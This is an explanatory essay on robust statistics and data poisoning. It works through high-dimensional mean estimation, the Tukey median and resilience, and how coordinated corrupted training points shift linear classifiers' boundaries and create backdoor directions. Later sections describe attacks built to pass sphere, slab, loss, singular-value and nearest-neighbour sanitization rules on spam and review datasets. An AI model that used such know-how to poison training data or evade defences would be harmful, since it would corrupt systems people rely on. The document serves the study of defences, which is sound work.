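Since the corrupted group is extreme along v, we might call a point an outlier if it is extreme along any direction. *Optimal outlier removal in high-dimensional spaces* (Dunagan and Vempala, 2004) uses a definition of this kind, in which a point is a β-outlier if, along some direction w, its squared distance from the mean is more than β times the average squared distance along w.

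Clean points can also count as outliers because the direction may depend on the point. Every clean point in the running example lies about 100 standard deviations from the mean along its own noise vector, so it is a β-outlier for any β below about 10,000. The corrupted points are no more extreme. Even if we allow only the 10,000 coordinate axes as directions, a clean point has a two-in-a-trillion chance of staying within three standard deviations of the mean on all of them.

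A larger sample or a different distribution wouldn't allow a much smaller β. The largest ratio over all directions is M(x)², the squared Mahalanobis distance, so this definition and the previous one are equivalent. If we rescale the data to have variance 1 in every direction, M(x)² becomes a sum of d squared coordinates that each average 1. Its average over the dataset is then d, so some points must reach at least d. Removing them and recomputing the covariance doesn't help, because the average over the remaining points is d again.

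Dunagan and Vempala prove that removing a small share of any distribution can eliminate all β-outliers for a threshold β that grows in proportion to d, apart from a logarithmic factor and factors for the share removed and the numerical precision of the data. The best earlier bound grew like d⁷. This result is useful for algorithms that break down when a few points dominate along some line, but it doesn't identify points that an adversary has added.

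### Judging points one at a time

A direction becomes informative when many points are extreme along it together. Two clean noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each is about 71 standard deviations out along the direction halfway between them, compared with 100 along its own direction. For k randomly chosen clean points, the figure along the best shared direction is about 100/√k. Choosing the most favourable of the 970,000 clean points raises this figure somewhat, but a calculation for the running example suggests that at most a few hundred clean points can deviate by 10 standard deviations along any one direction, whereas 30,000 corrupted points do.

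*Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) gives a result of this kind that doesn't require Gaussian data. If the variance is at most 1 in every direction, then with high probability only a small share of the clean points lie beyond a threshold along any direction. The threshold needn't grow with d if the number of points grows in proportion to d, whereas a single point's projection onto its own direction can still grow with d. The constants are loose, so the threshold would be about 960 for the running example.

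Apart from the batch version of typicality, the definitions above give each point its own score and compare it with a threshold. Some use the whole dataset to compute the score, but none measures whether many points deviate in a common direction. Corrupted points on the shell can move the mean far only if they do. Diakonikolas and Kane call this coordination a "conspiracy".

Dong and colleagues add that an adversary can mix strategies, giving some points a shared bias and others an unusual length, so a rule designed for one kind of corruption may miss the rest. They assume that someone with unlimited computing power could approximately identify the corrupted points by examining every subset that might be the clean data. In the running example, the number of ways to choose 970,000 points out of a million has more than 58,000 digits, so a practical test has to find the shared direction without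 trying every subset.

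## How far can a few ordinary-looking points move an estimated mean?

Corrupted points that lie no farther from the mean than clean ones can move an estimated mean by about ε√d. In the running example, this shift is 0.03 × 100 = 3, more than the 2 units between the positive mean and the midpoint of the two classes.

To derive this, write each corrupted point as μ + s·v + w. Here v is a direction of length 1 that all the corrupted points share, s is the distance they all move along it, and w is a random part, perpendicular to v, that differs from point to point. The average of the million positive points is then

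0.97·μ + 0.03·(μ + s·v) + small noise = μ + 0.03·s·v + small noise,

so the estimated mean moves by 0.03·s. A point on the shell satisfies s² + ‖w‖² = d = 10,000, which allows any s up to 100. Collecting more data doesn't help if the corrupted share stays the same.

The corrupted group in the previous section had s = 10, so it moved the mean by only 0.3. An adversary who wants a larger effect has to give each point less noise of its own, which brings the points closer together:

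| Shared shift s | Length of each point's own noise | Movement of the estimated mean | Distance between two corrupted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5 | 0.3 | 141 |
| 50 | 86.6 | 1.5 | 122 |
| 67 | 74 | 2.0 | 105 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

With s = 100, the corrupted points are copies of each other, and a search for duplicates would find them. With s = 67, there are no near-duplicates, and if v is spread evenly over the coordinates, each coordinate shifts by only 0.67 standard deviations. If v also points towards the negative class, these points are enough to move the estimated positive mean to the midpoint between the classes.

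### Outliers that matter and outliers that don't

Suppose the adversary instead puts each of the 30,000 points on the shell in its own random direction. The points are as far from the mean as before, but their deviations are nearly perpendicular to one another and mostly cancel. Their average deviation has length 100/√30,000 ≈ 0.58, so they move the estimated mean by only 0.017, well below the error of about 0.1 that the mean of a million points would have anyway.

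Diakonikolas and Kane point out in *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* that a defender can estimate a mean without telling such points from clean ones, which may be impossible with any test. The defender only has to deal with what they call the "consequential outliers", the ones that can substantially change the estimate. If 20,000 corrupted points have random directions and 10,000 share one, the defender can ignore the 20,000. This makes the problem easier than the one in the previous section, where the goal was to identify the corrupted points.

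### Discarding distant points

In one dimension, we can discard the most extreme values and average the rest. The remaining values all lie within a few units of the mean, so if 3% of them are corrupted, they can't move the average far. In high dimensions, the same reasoning gives a much weaker guarantee. In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) note that discarding points far from most of the others limits the error to about ε times the diameter of the clean data, and that this diameter usually grows with the dimension.

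In the running example, a cut-off must be about 104 to keep all the clean points, and an adversary who places the corrupted points just inside it moves the mean by 3.1. With the earlier, looser cut-off of 10√d = 1,000, the mean could move by about 30. A stricter cut-off can also increase the shift. If we discard every point more than 100 from the mean, we lose half the clean points, while the adversary can keep all the corrupted ones just inside. The corrupted share then rises to 5.8%, and the mean moves by 5.8.

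These figures assume that we can measure distances from the true mean, which we don't know. If we measure from the estimated mean instead, the corrupted points can look less like outliers than the clean ones do. With s = 100, the corrupted points lie 97 from the estimated mean, while a typical clean point lies slightly more than 100 from it.

Fitting a Gaussian by maximum likelihood doesn't help either. If the covariance is known to be the identity, the best-fitting centre is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the data, which is the ordinary mean (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*).

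### The median of each coordinate

The median worked well for single numbers, but if we take the median of each coordinate separately, small errors accumulate across coordinates. Suppose the adversary places all 30,000 corrupted points at μ + (1, 1, …, 1), which is √10,000 = 100 from μ and therefore on the shell. The corrupted values lie above the median in every coordinate, so each median is off by the same 0.04 as in the one-dimensional example (more precisely, 0.0388). Over 10,000 coordinates, the total error is 0.0388 × √10,000 ≈ 3.9.

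The ordinary mean would move by only 0.03 in each coordinate, or 3 in total, so the median is worse here. The median does not depend on how far out a corrupted value lies, so 3% of added points can never move it by more than 3.9, but it has no advantage over the mean when the corrupted values are moderate.

How much of this error falls along the direction that separates the classes depends on how μ is spread across the coordinates. The adversary can choose the sign of the shift in each coordinate. If μ is spread evenly over all 10,000, the median can move 3.9 towards the negative mean. It can move about 3.1 if the direction of μ is random, but only 0.04 if a single coordinate carries the whole signal. The coordinate-wise median would therefore be quite safe for a spam filter that relied on one word, but not for one that combined weak evidence from thousands of words.

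### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to the data, while the mean minimises the sum of squared distances. The geometric median doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and there are fast algorithms for computing it.

At the geometric median, the unit vectors pointing towards all the data points add up to zero. Suppose the corrupted points lie far out along v, and let t be the resulting error of the geometric median. Each corrupted point contributes a full unit along v. A clean point lies about 100 away, mostly sideways, so on average it contributes only about t/100 in the opposite direction. The two sides balance when

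970,000 × t/100 ≈ 30,000,

or t ≈ 3.1. The exact distance of the corrupted points hardly matters, so this estimator also resists extreme values while doing no better than the mean against points on the shell. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, use a balance of this kind to prove that its error can be of order ε√d even with unlimited data.

The geometric median behaves much like the mean in high dimensions because clean points are almost equally far from the centre. Unlike the mean, it divides each deviation by its length, which changes little when the lengths are nearly equal. *On the distance between mean and geometric median in high dimensions* (2025) proves that, for a large class of distributions, the two are about 1/√d apart on clean data, where d is the number of dimensions. In its simulations, the gap closed more slowly for heavy-tailed data.

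### The Tukey median

If we knew the direction v in which the adversary had moved the mean, we could project the data onto v and take an ordinary median, whose error along v would be only about 0.04. The Tukey median, which John Tukey proposed in 1975, extends this idea to every direction at once.

It uses a measure of how central a point is. To find the Tukey depth of a point p, consider every hyperplane through p and count the share of the data on each side. The depth is the smallest share found:

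depth(p) = the minimum, over all directions u of length 1, of the share of data points x with u·(x − p) ≥ 0.

A point outside the data cloud has depth 0, because some hyperplane through it has all the data on one side. The centre of a Gaussian has depth one half. The Tukey median is the deepest point, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median.

We can show in three steps that its error doesn't grow with d, assuming for now that there is enough data for the clean points to follow the Gaussian closely in every direction:

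1. Any hyperplane through the true mean μ has half the clean points on each side. Each side therefore holds at least 0.97 × 0.5 = 48.5% of the dataset, wherever the corrupted points are, so μ has depth at least 0.485.
2. Take another point p at distance r from μ, and the hyperplane through p at right angles to the line between them. The side away from μ holds at most all of the corrupted points and a share Φ(−r) of the clean ones, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below t. The depth of p is therefore at most 0.97·Φ(−r) + 0.03.
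3. The Tukey median is at least as deep as μ. If it lies at distance r, then 0.97·Φ(−r) + 0.03 must be at least 0.485, which gives r ≤ 0.08.

The dimension never enters the calculation, because each step looks at the data along a single direction.

The bound is larger if the adversary can also delete clean points. For an adversary who replaces a share ε of the data, the University of Washington lecture gives a bound of Φ⁻¹(½ + 3ε), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For ε = 0.03, this is 0.23. *When does the Tukey Median work?* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) reduces the 3ε to 2ε, which lowers the bound to 0.15. All of these bounds are far below 3.

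A limited sample adds an error of order √(d/n), as it does for the ordinary mean of clean data. This error is about 0.1 in the running example, and reducing it to the size of ε would take roughly d/ε², or 11 million, points. With fewer points than dimensions, the Tukey median offers no protection. Minsker and Shen (2024), in *Improved performance guarantees for Tukey's median*, show that every point in the convex hull then has the same depth, 1/n, so the Tukey median (defined as the centre of all the deepest points) is just the sample mean. They also show that when the clean coordinates are correlated, the sampling error can depend on the effective dimension instead of d.

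The proof also relies on symmetry, since it assumes that every hyperplane through the mean divides the clean data in half. For symmetric distributions in three or more dimensions, Zhu and colleagues show that the Tukey median can tolerate less than one third added points, or less than one quarter replaced points. Their counterexample at one quarter puts equal amounts of data at the four corners of a square in three-dimensional space, then lifts one corner out of the plane. The corners now form a tetrahedron in which every point has depth one quarter, so a Tukey median can lie as far away as the adversary likes. Without symmetry, the tolerable share can fall to 1/(d + 1) in d dimensions, which is about 0.01% when d is 10,000.

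### Resilience

We can drop the symmetry assumption if we instead require the clean data to be resilient. Steinhardt and colleagues call a set of points resilient if deleting any small share of them barely moves the mean. Formally, a set S is (σ, δ)-resilient around a point m if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − δ of its points has a mean within σ of m.

Resilience suggests a simple procedure: find any large resilient subset of the corrupted data and use its mean. In the running example, we would look for a set S′ of 970,000 positive points that stays within σ of some centre whenever we delete up to 30,000 of them. At least one such set exists if the clean set S is resilient, because S itself qualifies. We may well find a different one, but its centre must be close to that of S:

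- S and S′ each leave out 30,000 of the million points, so they have at least 940,000 points in common.
- These shared points are what remains of S after deleting at most 30,000 points, so their mean is within σ of the centre of S.
- They are also what remains of S′ after deleting at most 30,000 points, so their mean is within σ of the centre of S′.
- The two centres are therefore at most 2σ apart.

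For Gaussian data, the most damaging way to delete points is to remove all those beyond some threshold in one direction. Deleting 30,000 of 970,000 points this way moves the mean by 0.072, so with ample data the two centres are at most 0.14 apart.

S′ may contain corrupted points, but only if they have little effect on its mean. Suppose the adversary has put all 30,000 corrupted points at distance 100 in the same direction. If S′ contained more than about 1,400 of them, deleting them would move its mean by more than 2σ, so S′ wouldn't be resilient. If the corrupted points were in random directions instead, nearly all of them could stay. Resilience therefore distinguishes outliers that matter to the mean from those that don't, without scoring points individually.

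The argument also extends to data in which the clean points are a minority. No procedure can then reliably identify which group is clean. But Steinhardt and colleagues prove that if a share α of the data is clean and sufficiently resilient, we can find a list of at most 2/α candidate means, at least one of which is close to the true mean. If 40% of the data were clean, the list would have at most five candidates.

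### The best possible error

No method can do much better than the Tukey median on Gaussian data. As in one dimension, this is because an adversary can make two different clean distributions indistinguishable. According to *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, an adversary who adds a share ε of the points can do this if the total variation distance between the distributions (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event) is at most ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.03, two Gaussians with means 0.078 apart meet this condition. Any estimate must be at least 0.039 from one of those means, even with unlimited data, so the Tukey median's error bound of 0.08 is within about a factor of two of the best possible.

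If we know only that the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction, the best possible error is of order √ε. Suppose 97% of the values along some line are 0 and the other 3% are 1/√0.03 ≈ 5.8. The 3% could be genuine, which would make the true mean √0.03 ≈ 0.17 and the variance just under 1. Or an adversary could have added them to data that were all zeros. Both cases produce the same data, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.087 in one of them. Lai and colleagues use a similar construction for data with bounded fourth moments, meaning that the average fourth power of the deviation is limited in every direction.

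The best possible error therefore depends on how many extreme values the clean data might contain. The table leaves out constant factors, so its numbers are only good for comparing relative size. The rate for sub-Gaussian data, whose tails are about as thin as a Gaussian's or thinner, comes from *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019).

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the best possible error | Value for ε = 0.03 |
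|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε | 0.03 |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε·√(ln(1/ε)) | 0.06 |
| Bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.07 |
| Bounded variance | ε^(1/2) | 0.17 |

None of these rates depends on d, so an error of order ε√d is a weakness of particular estimators and is avoidable in principle.

There is no practical way to compute the Tukey median or the resilience estimate in general. The obvious methods check exponentially many directions or subsets, and computing the Tukey median of an arbitrary set of points is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm very probably doesn't exist. In 1997 Peter Huber complained that the recently proposed robust methods seemed unable to handle even a regression with 2,000 rows and 50 columns. Kamath writes that every method known before 2016 either took time exponential in the dimension or had an error that grew with a power of the dimension.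 That year, Lai and colleagues and Diakonikolas and colleagues published the first efficient algorithms that avoided both problems.

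## How do such points move a decision boundary?

When a classifier relies on estimated class means, corrupted points that shift one of those means also shift its decision boundary away from the correct place. The simplest such classifier assigns each input to the nearer of the two estimated means. In the running example, its error rate on clean data is 2.3%. Suppose the adversary places all 30,000 corrupted points, labelled positive, at μ + 100v, where v is a direction perpendicular to μ. The average error then rises to about 12%.

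Each corrupted point lies at a distance of 100 from the positive mean, as a typical clean point does. Moving along v doesn't change μ·x, so the corrupted points have the same projection onto the line between the true class means as the positive mean does.

### The nearest-mean classifier, step by step

1. The estimated positive mean moves by 3% of 100, from μ to μ + 3v. The negative mean stays at −μ.
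2. The classifier predicts the positive class when x is closer to μ + 3v than to −μ. If we write out both squared distances, the term ‖x‖² cancels and the rule becomes (2μ + 3v)·x > 4.5. The weight vector w is therefore 2μ + 3v, which has length √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the threshold b is 4.5.
3. A clean positive point has an average score w·x of 8, with a standard deviation of 5. The classifier gets it wrong when the score falls below 4.5, which is 0.7 standard deviations below average. This happens 24.2% of the time.
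4. A clean negative point has an average score of −8. The noise would have to raise it by 12.5, or 2.5 standard deviations, for the classifier to get it wrong, which happens 0.6% of the time.

The average error is 12.4%. Less concentrated groups raise the error less. When the points have a shared shift of 67 instead of 100, and random noise makes up the rest of each point's distance, the average error is about 5%. A shared shift of 10 hardly changes the error.

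### Rotation and displacement

The boundary has moved in two ways. It has rotated by 37°, the angle between 2μ + 3v and μ. It has also been displaced from the origin by b/‖w‖ = 0.9 towards the positive class, because it passes through the midpoint of the estimated means, which is now 1.5v. We can calculate what each change would do by itself:

| Boundary | Error on positive class | Error on negative class | Average error |
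|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Rotation only | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Displacement only | 13.6% | 0.2% | 6.9% |
| Both | 24.2% | 0.6% | 12.4% |

Rotation hurts both classes equally because it brings both true means closer to the boundary. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the accuracy for a boundary through the origin as Φ(w·μ / √(wᵀΣw)). In the running example, this is Φ(2·cos α), where α is the angle of rotation. The loss is small at first because the cosine changes slowly when α is near zero.

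Shifting the boundary raises accuracy on one class and lowers it on the other. For small shifts, the two effects nearly cancel, so average accuracy barely changes. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, prove a similar result for linear classifiers that minimise squared error: to first order in the corrupted share of the training data, average accuracy on clean data doesn't change. Large shifts lower average accuracy because the negative class started with an error rate of only 2.3%, so its accuracy can't rise enough to offset the positive class's losses.

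A defender with a few hundred trusted examples could largely undo the displacement by resetting the threshold, a single number, but undoing the rotation requires correcting 10,000 weights.

The rotation also makes the classifier respond to v, which is unrelated to the classes. Adding 4.2v to a typical negative input brings it to the boundary, although the input's random part has length 100. An adversary could use this as a backdoor even if the average error had barely changed.

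### Checking the line between the means

A defender might look for points that are extreme along the line between the class means. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) call this the slab defence in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The defender has to estimate the means, which helps in this case because the line between the estimates tilts towards v. The corrupted points lie 58 standard deviations out along that line, so the check would remove them all.

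But an adversary who expects the check can choose another shared direction that makes the corrupted points look central on the estimated line too. In the running example, such a group could stay at distance 100 from the positive mean and still raise the calculated average error to about 9%. The group would be extreme along the true line, but the defender can't see that line.

### Gradient balance

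Many classifiers minimise a total loss instead of using class means, usually with an added penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to keep the weights small, which is known as regularisation. At the minimum, a small change in the weights makes no difference to the total, so the gradients sum to zero:

λw + (sum of clean gradients) + (sum of corrupted gradients) = 0.

The gradient of one point's loss shows how that point pulls on the weights. For a linear classifier with hinge or logistic loss, the gradient is −c·y·x, where y is the label and c is the strength of the pull. With the hinge loss, c is 1 if the point's margin, y(w·x − b), is below 1, and 0 if it is above 1. With the smoother logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), c is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label.

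Alignment matters because the corrupted points' pulls along v add up, while the clean points' pulls mostly cancel. Each clean point contributes about 1, with a random sign, so almost two million of them add up to roughly 1,400 at most. If 30,000 corrupted points each pull at full strength with a component of √d = 100 along v, their total is 3,000,000. The weights then have to change until the clean points pull in the opposite direction, the corrupted points stop pulling, or the penalty balances the remaining pull.

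An estimated mean depends on the same kind of balance, except that every point pulls on it in proportion to its distance, however large that distance is.

### Points that fit well stop pulling

For the hinge and logistic losses, a point that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin has little or no effect on the boundary. In the running example, the best hinge-loss classifier on clean data puts the corrupted points at μ + 100v on the correct side of the boundary with a margin of about 4.7, so their gradients are zero. If the penalty were small, these 30,000 points would not affect a support vector machine, which is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on the weights. They would rotate the logistic regression boundary by less than a quarter of a degree.

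Such points barely rotate the least-squares boundary either, for a slightly different reason. Least squares penalises scores that are too high as well as too low, so it can't give much weight to a direction in which some points lie 100 units out. When the corrupted points share a shift s along v, the rotation is greatest at s ≈ 8, and even there it is less than 2°.

Flynn and colleagues prove that this rise and fall is general. Their data have the same geometry as the running example, with class means at ±μ and a shift αv perpendicular to μ, but their adversary takes points from one class and gives them the other label. For squared loss, the weight that the classifier puts on v is approximately

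Aα / (B + Cα²),

where A, B and C don't depend on α. It grows with α at first and then shrinks. For logistic regression it eventually falls at least as fast as (log α)/α. Flynn and colleagues also found that accuracy on clean data rose with α, since the model could fit distant corrupted points with only a small change to its weights. The attack worked best along directions in which the clean data vary least.

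The worked example depends on a classifier that uses means, so I would not use its 12% figure to predict the result for a support vector machine.

 That figure applies to the nearest-mean rule and to methods that behave like it.

Heavy regularisation produces one such method. If the penalty keeps the weights so small that every margin stays below 1, every point pulls at full strength, and w becomes proportional to the sum of y·x over the dataset. In the running example, that sum points along 2μ + 3v, so the boundary rotates by 37°, as it does for the nearest-mean classifier. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally made their attacks on a spam filter more damaging when the defender removed points far from the class means, although people often regard regularisation as protection because it limits the influence of any single point. They attribute this to the model's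 difficulty in fitting the clean and corrupted points at the same time.

### What it takes to move a loss-minimising classifier

Corrupted points can rotate a lightly regularised support vector machine only if it can't fit them with a small change. Suppose they lie 80 units from the positive mean along v and 60 units towards the negative class, which puts them beyond it. They are still 100 units from the positive mean, so a distance rule accepts them. The classifier can only fit them by rotating about 36°, and a calculation for the running example suggests that about 3,100 of them would be enough to keep it at that angle. The average error would be about 5%, with almost no displacement. The drawback for the adversary is that these points are 60 standard deviations out along the line between the true means.

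The damage therefore depends on how far the defence lets points stray along the directions the classifier uses. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, derive a simple bound from this. The corrupted model minimises the total loss, so its total can't be larger than the total for the clean model on the same data. Its error rate is therefore at most

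(clean model's average loss on clean data) + ε × (clean model's largest possible loss on a corrupted point),

where ε is the number of corrupted points per clean point, about 1.5% here. With the hinge loss, the first term is 0.06 in the running example. If corrupted points may lie anywhere within 100 of the positive mean, the second term is about 3.5, so the bound is useless. If something confined them to within 3 units of the positive mean along the true line, the second term would be 0.05 and the average error could not exceed about 11%. Classes that are far apart and have little spread make the first term small, and a small permitted region limits the second.

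Suya and colleagues also derive the exact optimal attack for one-dimensional Gaussian classes, with the size of the classifier's weight held fixed. The attack either shifts the boundary or, if the region where poisoned points are allowed is large enough, flips the weight's sign, so the classifier gets most points wrong.

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) shows that a small group of corrupted points cannot move logistic regression to some weight vectors, even if the points can lie anywhere. Clean points that a bad classifier gets wrong pull its weights towards zero. To hold the weights in place, corrupted points must pull outwards, and only points that the bad classifier gets right do so. The outward pull of each point, its margin times c, is at most 0.28 wherever the point lies. Holding the weights at the exact reverse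 of the best classifier in the running example therefore takes about 29 corrupted points for every clean one. Weights a hundred times smaller make the same wrong predictions but need only about 0.15 corrupted points per clean one. Least squares has no such minimum number of corrupted points if they can lie anywhere, because a single point's pull is unlimited in both directions.

Finding the smallest successful attack can be hard. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary who can only change labels and wants one particular test input misclassified. It proves that deciding whether fewer than a given number of changes is enough is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. In one dataset of handwritten digits, the paper's tool found a 0 that a linear classifier could classify as a 4 if two of the thousands of labels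 were changed.

### Two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that, for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, a strong attack needs only two distinct corrupted points, one per class. The proof assumes that the defender accepts only points inside a fixed region, and that the region for each class is convex, meaning that the average of any accepted points is also accepted. Under these assumptions, if some set of corrupted points leads to weights w, then a set that is no larger, made up of copies of two distinct points, leads to the same w.

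The proof starts from the gradient balance. For a given w, the penalty term and the sum of the clean gradients are fixed, so training ends at w if and only if the corrupted gradients add up to the vector that cancels both. Any other corrupted set whose gradients have the same sum at w has the same effect.

With the hinge loss, we can replace all the positive corrupted points that pull on the weights with copies of their average:

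- The sum of the gradients stays the same, because each point contributes −x. Two corrupted emails (3, 4) and (1, 2), for example, contribute −(4, 6) in total, and so do two copies of (2, 3).
- The average is inside the accepted region, because the region is convex.
- The copies still pull at full strength, because a group of points with margins below 1 has an average margin below 1.

The same argument works for the negative points, and points with no pull can be left out. For logistic regression, the average must be weighted because the strength c varies from point to point. The shape of the logistic loss ensures that the replacement never requires more copies than there were points. For a support vector machine with k classes, k(k − 1) distinct points are enough.

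The adversary therefore gains nothing from varying the corrupted points, so a defender can't expect them to be scattered. Concentrated points also look normal to a nearest-neighbour check, as we saw earlier. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem, since Koh and colleagues note that a little random noise makes the points distinct but keeps them close together. However, an attack with only two distinct points can still require thousands of copies of them. Lu and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't reduce the share of the data that an adversary has to control.

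The theorem allows fractional numbers of copies, which makes little difference for a large group. It also assumes that the accepted region stays fixed, whereas real defences usually recompute it from the data, including the corrupted points. Koh and colleagues argue that concentrating the points will usually make them look more normal, but they don't prove it. The required convexity holds for a limit on distance from the mean and for the slab defence, but not for the typicality rule, which accepts only points in the shell. The average of many points on the shell lies inside it, closer to the mean than any clean point, so the typicality rule would reject copies placed there even if it accepted every original point.

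## What did such points do to classifiers trained on real data?

Adding 3% corrupted points to a dataset of real emails raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%, even though the defender discarded the most anomalous-looking points before training. On a dataset of handwritten digits, adding 30% did almost no harm, provided that the defender knew the true class means. These results come from two early studies by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) calculated how much damage any attack could do to a classifier protected by two particular sanitization rules. Koh and colleagues followed in 2018 with a study of attacks designed to pass five rules, which was published in a journal in 2022.

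Both studies trained support vector machines, mostly on four datasets with two classes each:

| Dataset | Classes | Training points | Features | Error on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% |
| Dogfish | Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% |
| Enron | Spam and legitimate emails | 4,137 | Over 5,100 | 2.9% |
| IMDB | Positive and negative film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% |

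The features are pixels for the digits, the outputs of a neural network for the photographs, and words for the two text datasets. Both studies measure corrupted data as a percentage of the clean data, so 30% means 30 corrupted points for every 100 clean ones, or 23% of the combined set.

### A limit on what any attack can do

Steinhardt and colleagues combined two rules. The sphere rule keeps a point x with label y if it lies close enough to the mean μ_y of its class:

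‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y.

The slab rule from the previous section checks only the line between the class means. If μ_−y is the mean of the other class, it keeps x when

|(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s_y.

They typically set the cut-offs r_y and s_y strictly enough to discard 30% of the clean data. At first they also assumed that the defender knows the true class means. No real defender does, but if an attack succeeds even with this advantage, the rules are too weak.

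Trying out attacks can't show that a defence is safe, because somebody may later think of a better attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for an upper bound on the damage from all attacks that pass the rules. Their argument has four steps:

1. The classifier's average loss on new data is close to its average loss on the clean training data. This is an approximation. It holds if the training set is large enough and regularisation prevents overfitting.
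2. The total loss on the clean data is at most the total loss on the clean and corrupted data together, because a loss is never negative. This is always true.
3. The defender trains on all the clean points. This is also an approximation, since the rules discard some of them, but it does little harm unless the discarded points matter for the boundary.
4. As in the previous section, the trained model's total loss can't exceed that of any other model. The worst an attacker can do to any such model is to put every corrupted point where that model's loss is largest.

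The result is called a minimax bound, because the attacker maximises the loss and training minimises it:

loss after the attack ≲ min over w, b of [ average clean loss + ε × largest loss at any permitted point ].

Here ε is the number of corrupted points per clean point. The bound of Suya and colleagues in the previous section uses the model trained on clean data in place of the minimum, so it can only be looser. In the running example, with corrupted points allowed anywhere within 100 of the positive mean, that bound was about 3.6. The minimum is about 0.87, reached by a model with weights about one seventh as large as those of the model trained on clean data. Since every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, this guarantees only that the error stays below 87%. If a slab rule with the true means also keeps the corrupted points within 3 units of the positive mean along the true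 line, the bound drops to 0.10.

The computation also produces an attack, made of the worst permitted points for the models it tries. On both image datasets, the attack's total training loss came close to the bound, so no other permitted attack could have raised that loss much higher.

Steinhardt and colleagues certified that, with 30% corrupted data, the error could not exceed 7% on MNIST-1-7 or 10% on Dogfish, subject to the two approximations. None of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4%. The classifier fitted nearly all the corrupted points without getting much worse on the clean ones, so the corrupted points had little remaining influence. I trust the Dogfish certificate somewhat less because that dataset has fewer training images than features, so the first approximation depends more on regularisation.

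On IMDB, by contrast, 3% corrupted data, or 750 reviews, raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the defender knew the true means. The worst possible attack on IMDB may be stronger still, because both text datasets showed a wide gap between the attack and the upper bound. Part of that gap exists because a real document must contain a whole number of each word, and the bound ignores this constraint.

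### Corrupted points that move the rule

A real defender has to estimate the class means from data that include the corrupted points. When Steinhardt and colleagues tested this case, 30% corrupted data raised the error from about 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from about 1% to 22% on Dogfish. As in the previous section, the corrupted points tilted the estimated line between the class means, so points far on the wrong side of the other class could pass the slab rule.

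We can work out how far the points can go. Suppose they all have the same label and make up a share η of their class. Let q be the vector from the true mean of that class to the corrupted points, and D the vector from the other class's mean to the true mean of their own. The estimated mean moves by ηq, so the estimated line between the means points along D + ηq. The corrupted points look perfectly central on this line when

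q·(D + ηq) = 0,

which happens when they have moved η‖q‖²/‖D‖ towards the other class along the true line. In the running example, with η = 0.03, ‖q‖ = 100 and ‖D‖ = 4, this is 75 units, far past the negative mean.

This explains why the share of corrupted data matters so much. If two classes are equally large, adding corrupted points equal to 30% of the data, all with one label, makes them 37.5% of that class, while adding 3% makes them 5.7%. At the same distance from the true mean, the larger group can shift the estimated mean 6.6 times as far. The larger group also weakens the sphere rule, because its points are 37.5% closer to the estimated mean than to the true one.

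On MNIST-1-7, the rules with estimated means still worked with up to 5% corrupted data. The attack at 30% was also hard to find. Koh and colleagues later tried a more general method that repeatedly updated the rule as the corrupted points moved, but it raised the MNIST-1-7 error by only 7.5 percentage points. They were unsure whether the method was unsuitable or badly tuned.

### Five rules, and why the points passed them

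Koh and colleagues concentrated on attacks with at most 3% corrupted data, which they considered more realistic. The defender fitted each rule to the combined data and discarded the most extreme 5% of each class. The same corrupted points had to work against every rule, although the defender used only one at a time:

- The sphere rule discards points far from their class mean. So few corrupted points barely move the means, so the attacker could predict the cut-off from the clean data and stay inside it.
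- The slab rule failed for the same reason. On Enron it lowered the error after the attack by only a few percentage points.
- The loss rule trains a classifier on all the data and discards the points that it fits worst. The more successful attacks aimed for a particular bad classifier and used only points that this classifier would fit well.
- The singular-value rule finds a small set of directions that accounts for most of the data, then discards points that lie far outside it. A concentrated group is likely to pull one of these directions towards itself, which leaves less of each corrupted point outside the set.
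- The nearest-neighbour rule discards points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. The corrupted points had one another as neighbours.

The strongest attack raised the error to 24% on Enron and 29% on IMDB against whichever rule for removing outliers worked best. On Enron, the 3% of corrupted data was about 124 emails. Older attacks that did not try to pass the rules failed against them.

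Clustering was essential. When Koh and colleagues optimised the Enron points separately, the points ended up spread out, and the loss and singular-value rules removed many of them, keeping the error at or below 11%. This version also lacked a refinement for whole-number word counts, but removing that refinement from the clustered attack lowered the error by only a few percentage points. Clustering wasn't always enough, though. An attack that produced fairly concentrated points but didn't require them to have a low loss reached only 10% error against the loss rule.

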